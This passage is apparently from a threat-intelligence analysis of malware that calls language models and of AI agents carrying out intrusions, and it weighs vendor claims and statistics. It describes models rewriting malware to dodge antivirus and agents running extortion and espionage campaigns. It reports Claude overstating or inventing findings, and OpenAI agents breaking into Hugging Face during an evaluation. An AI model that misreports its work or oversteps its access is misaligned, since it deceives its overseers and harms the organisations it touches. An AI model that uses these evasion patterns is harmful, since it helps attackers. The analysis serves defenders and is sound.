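Russo called the operation "fairly primitive". He said people had scripted all of the control and left only low-level work to the model. His own team had built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory. He considers LAMEHUG a pilot, which would explain why a group as capable as APT28 accepted an extra point of failure for so little benefit. Google found newer versions with further changes, so the developers apparently thought the idea was worth pursuing. But the pilot theory is inferred from the tool's simplicity, and APT28 hasn't explained why it used the tool.

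### PROMPTFLUX and QUIETVAULT

PROMPTFLUX, a more ambitious program, was a dropper, which is malware that installs other software. It prompted Gemini to rewrite the dropper's source code so that antivirus products wouldn't recognize the new version. One variant was meant to do this every hour. The rest of the program was conventional. It opened a harmless installer as a decoy and tried to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Google could not link it to a known group, but the filenames suggested that its author wanted money and had no particular victims in mind.

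The rewriting distinguishes PROMPTFLUX from older malware, but the developer had switched off the self-update function in the version that Google Threat Intelligence Group describes most fully. Hourly rewriting would also require a very reliable model. If one rewrite in 20 were faulty and a faulty rewrite stopped the program, only about 29% of copies would still work after a day. When xorlab built an experimental malware agent, roughly 20% of the code that models generated for it didn't work. That code did different things, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that one in 20 is not a pessimistic assumption.

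Google's November 2025 report rates PROMPTFLUX as experimental in a table. Its summary could easily suggest that both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL were in use, because it says attackers were deploying AI-enabled malware "in active operations" and its first key finding names the two together.

QUIETVAULT is one of the families that Google observed in operations. xorlab treats it as the same malware that others call s1ngularity. It uses conventional code to steal the access tokens that programmers use for GitHub, where they store code, and for NPM, a service that distributes shared software components. It then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for other secrets. These tools run on the victim's model account, so the malware doesn't need its own. QUIETVAULT puts the secrets it finds in a publicly accessible GitHub repository.

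A model is more plausibly useful in QUIETVAULT than in LAMEHUG. A fixed program can search for tokens whose format its author knows, but people also leave passwords in notes, scripts and other places that no author could list in advance. A model can sometimes recognize these secrets from context, though it will miss some, as the models in the New York University ransomware prototype did. Google doesn't report how many secrets the AI tools found that the conventional code would have missed. QUIETVAULT is therefore good evidence that criminals have successfully used malware that calls a model, but much weaker evidence that the model helped them.

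### HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* added HONESTCUE, which the company had first seen in September 2025. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini to write the code for its second stage, which downloads and runs another piece of malware. Malware authors have written such code many times, so, as with LAMEHUG, HONESTCUE's author could have included it from the start.

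The HONESTCUE samples came from a single VirusTotal account and differed slightly, as if someone were repeatedly changing and testing the code. Google thinks the author was one person or a small group with modest technical skill, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. It did not connect HONESTCUE to any known group or report any victims. In the same report, Google said it had not yet seen state-backed attackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

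HONESTCUE is easy to confuse with PROMPTFLUX, and Google seems to have done so. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE as requesting Gemini's help to modify itself. The February analysis specifically says that HONESTCUE doesn't do this, and the May wording closely follows Google's earlier description of PROMPTFLUX. This is probably an editing mistake, but anyone counting self-modifying malware from the May report would count one family too many.

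PROMPTSPY, first identified by ESET, is a backdoor that gives an attacker continuing access to an Android phone. Unlike the earlier families, it gives the model information about the device to respond to. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns a gesture, such as a tap or swipe, and where on the screen to make it. The malware then performs the gesture.

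A model is useful here because phone makers arrange their menus differently, so a fixed series of taps that works on one phone may hit the wrong button on another. The first public reports described a single use, keeping PROMPTSPY pinned in the list of recent apps. Google found that a separate part of the program supplied this goal, rather than the main instructions, and concluded that the developers probably intended the model to handle other tasks too. That seems a fair reading of the design, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the model for other tasks.

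Google's description of PROMPTSPY as a primary example of malware that can act "devoid of human supervision" applies to its individual gestures but not to the whole operation. The operators can restart the malware on an inactive phone and change the servers and model keys it uses. Conventional code captures the victim's PIN or unlock pattern and interferes with attempts to uninstall the program. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTSPY and found no app containing it on Google Play. Its analysis describes what the malware can do but doesn't mention any confirmed victims.

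### CLOSEDQUORUM

CLOSEDQUORUM lets a panel of hosted models choose its next action without an operator. It queries up to four models in turn (from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google), and each votes for an action. The malware takes the action with the most votes, and DeepSeek's vote breaks a tie. According to Fetterman, the malware's purpose is to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The models have less freedom than this arrangement suggests. The choices Decipher describes include stealing data, generating and running further malicious code, and keeping the program on the machine, plus the "move" option, which doesn't work. A vote to steal starts three theft functions at once, so the models don't decide which kinds of data to take. A conventional program could do most of this in a fixed order. Generating further code is more open-ended, and a model might produce something that the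 malware's author had not written beforehand.

Restricting the models to a menu is reasonable because they can be unreliable when left alone. In xorlab's experiment, the agents set their own subtasks and tended to continue when they should have stopped, such as by searching for a Bitcoin wallet on a machine that didn't have one. CLOSEDQUORUM's author wrote the theft functions in advance, so the models only have to vote to steal for the program to start those functions. Fetterman lists several ways the panel can still fail, including refusals, limits on how often a customer can query a model, and answers in the wrong format. If no model gives a usable answer, the program waits and tries again.

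Talos learned most of this by reading the program's code rather than observing an attack. The public build contained placeholder keys, so the providers would presumably have rejected its queries, and it would have kept waiting and retrying. The address for sending out stolen data was also a dummy. Reading the code can establish that the voting procedure exists and which functions it can start, but not how often four real models would agree on an action, whether their choices would be sensible, or how long the program would last on a protected computer.

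Despite the placeholders in the public build, working copies of the program may exist elsewhere. Development builds showed Talos that the developer inserted the keys when compiling the program, so the public build may be a template. Talos also connected the developer to criminal forum posts from as early as 2025 about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards, so CLOSEDQUORUM is unlikely to be another university project. The model providers may be the only outsiders with records that could show whether anyone has run a working copy.

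### A wider role, but few confirmed victims

*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarizes two further cases from Google's September 2026 report that come close to model-calling malware. DUSTMAKER is a credential stealer that the criminal group TeamPCP has used since April 2026. Google describes it as attacking the AI coding assistants on victims' machines, not asking a model for instructions, so it doesn't clearly belong with the six.

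The second case involves UNC6508, a group that Google links to China. Google suspects it of breaking into organizations' cloud accounts and running an open-weight model there, out of sight of the companies that provide hosted models. If confirmed, this would be an example of attackers outside the laboratory running a model on victims' computing power, which the Toronto worm did only in a separate laboratory test. It would not show that a worm can install and run a model by itself as it spreads, because Google suspects the group of setting up the model.

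Over the 14 months from LAMEHUG to CLOSEDQUORUM, the model's role expanded from writing commands for tasks that people had chosen to deciding which actions to take. Evidence of successful use did not grow as quickly. Both families with confirmed use became public in 2025, and both gave the model a supporting role. The model has more control in PROMPTSPY and CLOSEDQUORUM, but the published evidence for those two covers their design rather than their use. Six families that a handful of companies chose to publicize are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that malware becomes more successful as its author lets a model make more of the decisions.

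One possible explanation is that researchers now find these programs earlier. SentinelLABS can search for embedded keys and requests without waiting for a victim to report an attack, so its searches will find drafts as well as finished tools. Proof-of-concept and research code was the largest category in Unit 42's collection of AI-related samples. Some recent families may therefore look unsuccessful only because someone found them before their developers had finished, and confirmed victims could still emerge.

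Attackers may also have less reason to put the model's decisions inside the malware. Wüest argued in his 2025 talk that attackers gained no significant benefit from malware driven entirely by AI. He expected them to run automated frameworks on their own machines and use small, simple programs to carry out the commands on the victim's. Later developments fit that prediction fairly well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) opened with attackers' growing use of autonomous multi-agent systems. Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one such framework exploited already patched flaws without human input.

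## Have AI agents carried out whole intrusions against real targets?

Since mid-2025, AI agents have done most of the hands-on work in several break-ins at real organizations. In at least one campaign, they took part in every stage from finding victims to writing the ransom note. People still made some of the decisions, but which ones varied widely between cases. Several companies say they have found the first attack of this kind, and they disagree mostly about those decisions.

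### Why it matters where the agent runs

Wüest's prediction that attackers would keep the AI on their own machines makes sense because it leaves the victim less to find. An agent on the attacker's side sends its commands over the network, as a human intruder would. It can log in with a stolen password and then use the same tools as professional security testers. The victim's computers need not hold any file containing the embedded requests and keys that researchers use to find malware like LAMEHUG. If an agent had made the administrator login at Capita, the company's record of it would probably have looked the same.

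The spies described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) worked in roughly this way. They relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools and put their own development effort into connecting Claude to those tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, links a series of data thefts to the criminal collective ShinyHunters. Most of those intrusions began with compromised credentials.

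Working from outside the victim's machines also lets the operator repair the harness during a campaign without touching them. In the espionage campaign, Claude kept records that let operators resume an interrupted operation days later and take over from one another.

The provider of a hosted model can still watch the agent, which is how Anthropic found its cases, but outside researchers usually can't. Malware leaves a file that several companies can examine, whereas the best record of an agent-run intrusion may be in one AI company's logs.

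### One criminal and at least 17 organizations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic says the campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude searched for vulnerable remote-access systems, helped to break in, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data and wrote the ransom notes. It also decided which data to take and how much to demand, which one might expect a criminal to decide personally. It analyzed the victims' stolen financial records to set the amounts. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

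The operator gave Claude written guidance on which methods to prefer and which victims to prioritize. Anthropic describes the model as providing real-time assistance and guidance, which suggests that the operator worked alongside it during the break-ins. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, nevertheless told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. But in November Anthropic wrote of the same campaign that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations".

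Those two statements are compatible if "end-to-end" means the AI took part in every stage of the attack, but most readers would probably take it to mean that the AI didn't need a person. Later claims about autonomous attacks have the same ambiguity.

All the evidence for this case comes from Anthropic. The ransom notes and attack summaries in its report are simulations it made to illustrate the originals, so outsiders can't judge how good Claude's work was. Anthropic says it gave technical indicators to "key partners".

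### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a much larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It also found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

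People chose the targets. Claude then explored the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried out stolen credentials and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. It stopped for human approval before going from exploring a system to attacking it, and people had the final say on which data to take and keep. Anthropic is less clear about lateral movement. In one place it says people authorized the use of stolen credentials to move through a network, and in another it mentions only access to particularly sensitive systems. Either way, the user's role was close to the one that Feng and colleagues call an approver, whereas in the extortion campaign it had been closer to a collaborator.

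The report's best-known estimate is that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Recorded Future cites a human share of about 10%, which is the bottom of Anthropic's range. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak, the campaign carried out several operations per second, far too many for a person typing. The model also took in much more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

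These are good reasons to believe that the operation was heavily automated, but they don't establish a percentage unless we know what is being measured. Anthropic gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the review took five to 20 minutes. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter jobs, people accounted for about 3% to 5% of the time, well below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. The campaign figure must therefore include other human work or measure something other than time. It's also unclear whether the campaign figure counts the effort of building the harness, which might have been considerable.

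According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but gives no figures for how often they happened or how long the checking took.

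### What the critics objected to

Several security researchers objected that the November report lacked technical evidence. It names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise (traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organizations can look for in their own records). Without these, nobody outside Anthropic and the parties it informed can check the account or find further victims. The report also says the Chinese state sponsored the group, but does not explain how Anthropic determined this.

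Part of this has an innocent explanation, because attackers who use common tools leave few distinctive files, and Anthropic says it notified authorities and shared information with affected organizations. But that doesn't explain the missing network addresses. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several groups, including addresses the attackers used, so the company can evidently publish them.

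Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI and ends the report by urging security teams to use AI for defense. But it also admitted that spies had used its product to get into government agencies, which a company would be unlikely to make up. Other companies with separate evidence have since reported agents doing similar work, which makes the general account more credible but doesn't confirm this particular campaign.

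### The same way of working in more hands

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the espionage group's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations it describes, agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people set the targets and reviewed what to steal. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common this division of labor is in misuse generally.

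The most automated case was a theft by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate. After breaching a software provider, the attacker took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. It doesn't say which part they didn't do, or who decided to attack a supplier to reach its customers.

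A Russian espionage operation combined automation with closer human control. Anthropic links it to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard and identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators stepped in mainly to refine their automated workflows, but agents moved through victims' networks "under the actor's direction". Microsoft had described one of the operation's techniques in July, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

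A Russian-speaking criminal used AI agents to attack about 30 AI companies in around four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The agents made it practical to repeat one attack against each company with small adjustments, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its own case in the same month. A criminal broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure and used it to run a group of agents that collected other organizations' credentials. The attack took place in the second quarter of 2026, according to CyberInsider.

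ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a whole campaign in less than six hours. The criminal supplied a simple prompt and a set of instructions prepared in advance. Without manual intervention, the agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they came up. They collected thousands of credentials.

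ITPro gives two versions of who carried out the initial break-in. Its opening sentence says that AI agents compromised the cloud infrastructure. In its fuller account, the attacker compromised it first to have somewhere to run the agents, and CyberInsider's version is similar. The second version seems more likely. If it is right, a person may have done the one part of the operation that required getting into a particular organization.

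Each of the thousands of stolen credentials may give an attacker a way into an account, but neither ITPro nor CyberInsider reports what the criminal did with them, so their number can't be taken as a count of intrusions. The agents automated shallow attempts on many targets, so failing on any one of them hardly mattered.

Google's report is probably based on broader evidence than Anthropic's cases are. According to CyberInsider, it draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, on Google's tracking of attackers, and on activity that Google's platforms detected. Incident investigators can examine the victim's systems, which an AI company can't do from its own logs.

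### exploit_agent

Google reported in September that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Riley (2026) writes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that this changed two months later. The framework, which Google calls exploit_agent, is the one Markovic described. When the maker of a popular web application releases a security patch, exploit_agent uses several models to infer which flaw the patch fixes. It then writes an exploit and runs it without human approval.

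The framework therefore targets organizations that have not yet installed a patch. It doesn't need zero-days like the one that Google describes in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* and believes an attacker developed with AI.

Google found exploit_agent, along with data taken from victims, on a server that the tool's operators had left exposed. The victims appear to have been French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google hasn't named a group or a state. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the description "Russian-speaking" is based on comments in the code. One comment is an instruction to the user on where to enter account keys, so the author and the user may have been different people, or the author may have been an AI coding assistant answering in the user's language.

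Otto writes that Google's analysts believe the operation was the first cyberattack that AI ran with no human at any stage. But in the sentence he quotes, Google says only that attackers used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". Those steps get an attacker into a system. The server also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. Neither Otto nor Riley says whether an agent or a person ran these scripts, or how much of the stolen data came from the automated exploits. The published accounts are therefore much stronger evidence of automated entry than of a fully automated intrusion.

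Google also saw attackers use open-source agent frameworks for individual steps of live intrusions, though these frameworks leave noisy traces that make them easier to detect for now. An attack on the US aerospace sector used an offensive framework called CAIRN, which is apparently unrelated to the toolkit in Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* that Talos made for defenders.

### Which one was first?

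Another candidate is an attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026 as "the first documented case of agentic ransomware", a claim quoted in Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*. An agent got into an exposed server, moved on to the victim's main database server and carried out an extortion attack there. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items but never saved the key, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026). The victim could not have recovered the data by paying, an outcome that Raz and colleagues had warned about.

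That headline overstates the evidence. CyberScoop reported that the agent did not carry out every step, and Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes it as autonomous "after initial deployment", so a person at least deployed it.

| Case | Targets | What the AI did | Decisions people kept | Outcome | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, disclosed August 2025 | At least 17 organizations | Took part in every stage; chose data and ransom amounts | Preferred methods, priorities among victims, direction during break-ins | Data stolen; payments unknown | Anthropic, from use of its model |
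| Espionage, disclosed November 2025 | About 30 organizations | 80% to 90% of tactical work | Targets, permission to attack, which data to take | A handful of intrusions | Anthropic, from use of its model |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | A company's database server | Most of the break-in and the extortion | Deployment; others unclear | Data encrypted beyond recovery | Sysdig |
| Six-hour operation, disclosed September 2026 | Many organizations, unnamed | Planned, built and ran the campaign with little supervision | The goal, the agents' instructions, probably the first break-in | Thousands of credentials stolen | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
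| exploit_agent, disclosed November 2026 | French websites | Found and exploited patched flaws unattended | Setting up the framework; probably the choice of targets | Data stolen; the AI's share unclear | Google Threat Intelligence Group, from an exposed server |

The companies' own claims conflict less than the headlines do, and all three could be true. In November 2025 Anthropic claimed the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and "largely" allows for the approvals. Sysdig's claim covers only ransomware, and Google's covers finding and exploiting flaws. All three claims are limited to documented attacks, and an earlier one may have gone unnoticed.

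The table doesn't show operators steadily handing more decisions to models over time. The 2025 extortionist let the model choose which data to steal. The spies Anthropic caught soon afterwards automated far more of the labor but kept that choice for themselves. The most likely reason is that they had more to lose from mistakes. A spy who sets off an alarm in a government ministry may lose access that will be hard to regain, whereas a criminal who misjudges a ransom demand loses one payment. The operators of exploit_agent could presumably tolerate even more failures, since they could move on to other unpatched websites.

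If this explanation is right, the number of decisions left to people depends on how much a failure would hurt the attackers, as well as on the model's ability. Attackers would remove the last human approvals from cheap, indiscriminate attacks first, and might keep approvals in careful espionage long after models could manage alone. The approvals in the 2025 espionage campaign would therefore not be a good measure of what Claude could not do.

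In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, without a human attacker making any decisions. The evaluation organization METR investigated the incident in August.

The public record has much less on unattended agents working their way through one organization's network for days. The closest case is probably in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io. In July 2026 the company found exposed files on an attacker's server that showed an agent exploring the ministry's network on its own. The server also held exploits and stolen credentials, so the agent didn't start from nothing. Hunt.io caught the operation partway through. Exploring a network is only one phase of an intrusion, but it took up most of the week at Capita.

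## How common is it?

The documented cases are only those that somebody found and chose to publish, so we can't use them to estimate how often attackers use AI. Several security companies have tried to count more systematically. Their totals range from about nine malware families to more than 22,000 files, mostly because they counted different things. Malware that queries a model while it runs appears to be rare on victims' machines, though the best data on this are old and cover one company's customers. Agent-run intrusions are harder to count, because they may leave no malware to find.

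### Twelve files out of 405

Arctic Wolf has published the largest count, but Unit 42's is more useful because Unit 42 also checked whether the malware reached anyone. It collected 405 samples with some AI element from VirusTotal, published research and its parent company's file-analysis service. It then looked for each one in telemetry, the records that security products send back from the machines and networks they protect. Only 12 samples (3.0%) had appeared on customers' computers. About 15 to 20 appeared in a separate set of records, which covered files that customers' firewalls and computers had forwarded for analysis.

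Research code was the largest part of the other 97%. Many of these programs targeted only the machine they ran on or a private network, and some of the ransomware listed a Bitcoin payment address that nobody can withdraw from. Other samples came from security teams testing whether their defenses would catch AI malware that was already public. These teams often uploaded the same file several times in quick succession during office hours. The rest was ordinary malware with AI branding. Unit 42 doesn't give a number for each category.

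The 3% figure is the share of collected AI-related samples that turned up on customers' machines, not the share of malware or attacks that involve AI. If a hundred more students uploaded prototypes to VirusTotal, the percentage would fall even if criminals did nothing differently. The figure also doesn't show how far each sample spread. One of the 12 appeared at more than 50 organizations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

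### What the 12 files were

| Family | Files | What it is | Link to AI, according to Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | 8 | Ransomware | A model probably wrote part of the code |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | A fake recipe-finding app that installs a backdoor | Poses as an AI application |
| Oyster | 1 | A backdoor inside a fake Dropbox installer | Attackers use AI to write delivery code of this kind |
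| Rhadamanthys | 1 | An information stealer | Came at the end of an "AI-enabled" chain of infection |
| Unnamed | 1 | A file posing as part of a Chinese security product | Arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the five as calling a model while running. Recipe Lister, which reached more than 50 organizations, and the unnamed file both seem to have qualified only because of their branding. For Oyster, Unit 42 makes a general remark about how attackers use AI but gives no evidence about this sample. The dataset did include ransomware that calls a model, but apparently none of it reached a customer. So probably none of the malware found on customers' machines was model-driven in the narrow sense of using a model during the attack.

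### FunkSec

FunkSec accounts for most of the 12 files and is one of the best-documented cases of criminals using AI to write ransomware. Unit 42 reports seven variants, all compiled between 1 and 6 January 2025. However, its file list contains eight FunkSec files, which is the number needed to reach the total of 12.

Unit 42 thinks seven builds in six days suggest help from a model. The pace alone is weak evidence, because a programmer can make a small change and recompile a program several times in an afternoon. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) offers better evidence. The comments in the FunkSec group's published scripts are in perfect English, but its members write very basic English elsewhere, and the group linked the ransomware's development to AI. Zezula (2025), in *Decrypted*, an analysis for the company behind Avast antivirus, reports the group's own estimate that AI contributed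 to about 20% of its operations.

FunkSec's ransomware wasn't very good. Check Point Research found that the program repeats the same operations throughout, including a file-encrypting routine that it calls in five places. Zezula writes that the samples "mostly fail to work", and Avast has released a free tool for recovering the files that the ransomware did encrypt.

FunkSec became famous for claiming more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. Zezula counted 113 claimed victims in total, so about three quarters of the claims came before the first known sample of the finished ransomware, which reached VirusTotal on 31 December. Zezula infers that the gang started out by stealing data and threatening to publish it, and added encryption later. Some of the claims may also be false, since Check Point Research found that many of the leaked datasets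 came from older leaks by political hackers. The AI-written ransomware therefore probably had little to do with the group's reputation.

There is also some doubt about how the eight files got onto customers' machines. Check Point Research published identifiers for all eight on 10 January 2025. All eight later appeared in Unit 42's results, but only four of the other 397 samples did. FunkSec may have used every build against Palo Alto Networks' customers, but some customers may have been trying out published samples, as security teams do. Unit 42 excluded test accounts and considers all 12 files genuine attacker activity. Excluding those accounts would not rule out someone running a sample on an ordinary work computer.

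### What the search could have missed

The endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025, but Unit 42 presented its findings as the state of AI malware in August 2026, more than a year later. All six known families of model-calling malware became public after the records end, so the records can't show whether any of them has reached these customers since. Unit 42 also doesn't say when its 405 samples were made. Any made after June 2025 could not have matched the records, and including them would have lowered the percentage.

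The search could also find only exact copies, because Unit 42 identified each sample by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so a new build of known malware would not have matched. This is a bigger problem for AI-written malware than for most malware if Unit 42 is right that a model makes it almost effortless to produce new variants.

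All 12 files set off alerts, and Unit 42 concludes that the AI component doesn't help malware escape detection. That conclusion is reasonable for these files but less certain for malware in general, because the collection contained only malware that somebody had already noticed. The customers were also paying for fairly advanced protection. A small business without it might be an easier target, and Unit 42 would have no record of the attack.

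A search for files would also miss most of the agent-run intrusions that Anthropic and Google have reported. The Unit 42 figure is therefore evidence about AI-related malware in early 2025, but has almost no bearing on how often agents broke into networks in 2026.

### From nine families to 22,000 files

Arctic Wolf used rules to search several malware repositories for signs of AI, such as tutorial-style comments in the code. It counted 22,331 matching files between February 2025 and February 2026, about 55 times as many as Unit 42 collected. About 8% of the files, or roughly 1,800, showed signs of calling a model at runtime.

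A file can match such a rule without being malicious. SentinelLABS spent a year searching VirusTotal for embedded model keys and found more than 7,000 files, according to SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most were harmless software whose developers had accidentally exposed their keys. Arctic Wolf searched collections of malware, so it probably picked up a smaller share of harmless files, but its analysts examined only 92 samples in depth.

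Arctic Wolf also reports that signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of the files, and suggests that this reflects evasion or new kinds of code. But some of those files may have been harmless or broken. Arctic Wolf found samples that crashed immediately because they tried to load a component that doesn't exist.

Even a real call to a model may not help the attacker. An earlier Unit 42 study found malware that queried a model for advice but had no code for acting on the reply. Arctic Wolf describes much of the runtime use it saw as primitive, such as generating names or messages. It could link only 1.4% of its files, about 310, to known attacks or groups. This doesn't confirm Unit 42's similarly small figure of 3%, because a link to a known group doesn't show that a file reached a victim, and files from unknown criminals can still infect thousands of people.

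Talos's count is at the low end. Fetterman told Wired that he had expected a boom in AI-enabled malware when he first saw LAMEHUG. About a year later he could find only around nine named families, including research prototypes, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). He found about 20 more samples while developing CAIRN, the toolkit that also found CLOSEDQUORUM.

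CAIRN's design helps explain how there can be nine families and 22,000 files. Fetterman says the toolkit searches information about files, such as the text they contain, without running them. It separates files that merely contain traces of AI from those with other features suggesting that an attacker is using AI. Matching a file to a named malware family is a further step. Arctic Wolf's total of 22,000 files is close to a count of files with traces of AI. The nine are named families that researchers have described publicly, and one family can include many files.

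Recorded Future gives no total for AI malware. It rates the activity it saw in the first half of 2026 at Levels 1 to 3 on its AIM3 maturity scale, meaning AI mostly helped with particular tasks and did not run whole attacks. One example is CANFAIL, malware aimed at Ukrainian organizations, which contains model-written decoy code to confuse analysts. Familiar programs still dominated the malware that Recorded Future received. The remote-access program AsyncRAT ranked first, and at least half of the top ten had also been in the top ten a year earlier.

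That rating covers only malware, so other attacks that used AI during those months could rate higher. Recorded Future had already placed the 2025 espionage campaign at Level 4, and some of the agent-run thefts that Anthropic later disclosed may belong there too. Recorded Future also found that attackers exploited 215 software flaws in the period, up 34% from a year earlier. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the company doesn't estimate by how much, so the increase doesn't show how many attacks used AI.

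| Source | Period | What it counted | Result | Evidence of use on victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Endpoint records, December 2024 to June 2025 | Files with any AI element, including branding | 405 | 12 on customers' computers |
| Arctic Wolf | February 2025 to February 2026 | Files matching rules for signs of AI | 22,331 | 1.4% linked to known attacks or groups |
| Talos | Up to September 2026 | Named families, then further samples | About 9 families and 20 samples | Not part of the count |
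| Recorded Future | January to June 2026 | Maturity of AI-enabled malware activity | Levels 1 to 3 | Some cases; no total |

Adding these numbers together would be meaningless. Several of the companies draw on VirusTotal, so one file could appear in more than one count. The companies' definitions also differ. FunkSec, for example, belongs in Unit 42's count because a model helped write it, but it probably falls outside Talos's definition.

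### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

The best-known figure for AI in cybercrime came from a working paper that its publisher later withdrew. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". They attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to groups that used AI. Two of the four worked in the MIT Sloan School of Management's cybersecurity group and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

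The figure of 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight ransomware groups. Siegel and colleagues didn't check whether any particular attack involved AI. They counted all of a group's attacks if they believed it used AI for anything, so a group that had once used a chatbot to improve an email could have hundreds of its attacks counted as "AI-driven".

They also had little basis for labeling the groups. For LockBit, the largest, they cite a general US government advisory. For Akira, they cite a web article with a headline warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but they used this prediction to classify attacks from 2024.

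The denominator, 2,811, seems to leave out some ransomware groups. Siegel and colleagues present it as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks, but it exactly equals the sum of the 2024 figures for the ten groups in a later table. The 80.83% is the share of those attacks attributed to eight of the ten groups. The other two, Play and Medusa, had 539 attacks between them. The table's heading calls all ten groups "AI associated", and counting them all by the paper's own method would give 100%.

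The paper makes other errors that should have alerted a reader who knew the field. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya, the 2017 worms, as AI-powered. It also credits FunkSec with 34 attacks in 2023, although the group only appeared in late 2024. FunkSec has the best public evidence of AI use among the eight groups, but it accounts for 74 of the 2,272 attacks, and those are mostly the doubtful claims from before its ransomware existed.

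People stated the claim more strongly as it spread. MIT's cybersecurity group, CAMS, wrote in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that researchers had been "able to determine" that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data".

Kevin Beaumont, a researcher who said he monitored many of these gangs, called the paper "almost complete nonsense" and said its claims about them were untrue, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports. MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was being updated. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Both points may be right, but the paper had claimed to measure that use already. Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*,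 an MIT Sloan article on the same research, now carries a note saying that the editors removed its references to the paper.

The paper's failure isn't evidence that AI use is rare. Many ransomware gangs may well use chatbots for something by now. A figure that counted any such use would be high but would give defenders almost no useful information, because it would count a translated ransom note the same as a break-in run by an AI agent.

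### What security companies gain

Security companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate new threats, since frightened customers buy protection. They can also profit from reassuring customers. Unit 42's practical message is that existing defenses already catch AI malware, and its parent company sells those defenses. In the report, Unit 42 names the products and tells customers that these products detected the threats "out of the box".

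Arctic Wolf reports a surge of AI-assisted malware, much of which signature-based antivirus missed. It also reports that its own product blocked most of the samples it tested before they could run. The company sells newer kinds of detection, so both findings serve its commercial interests.

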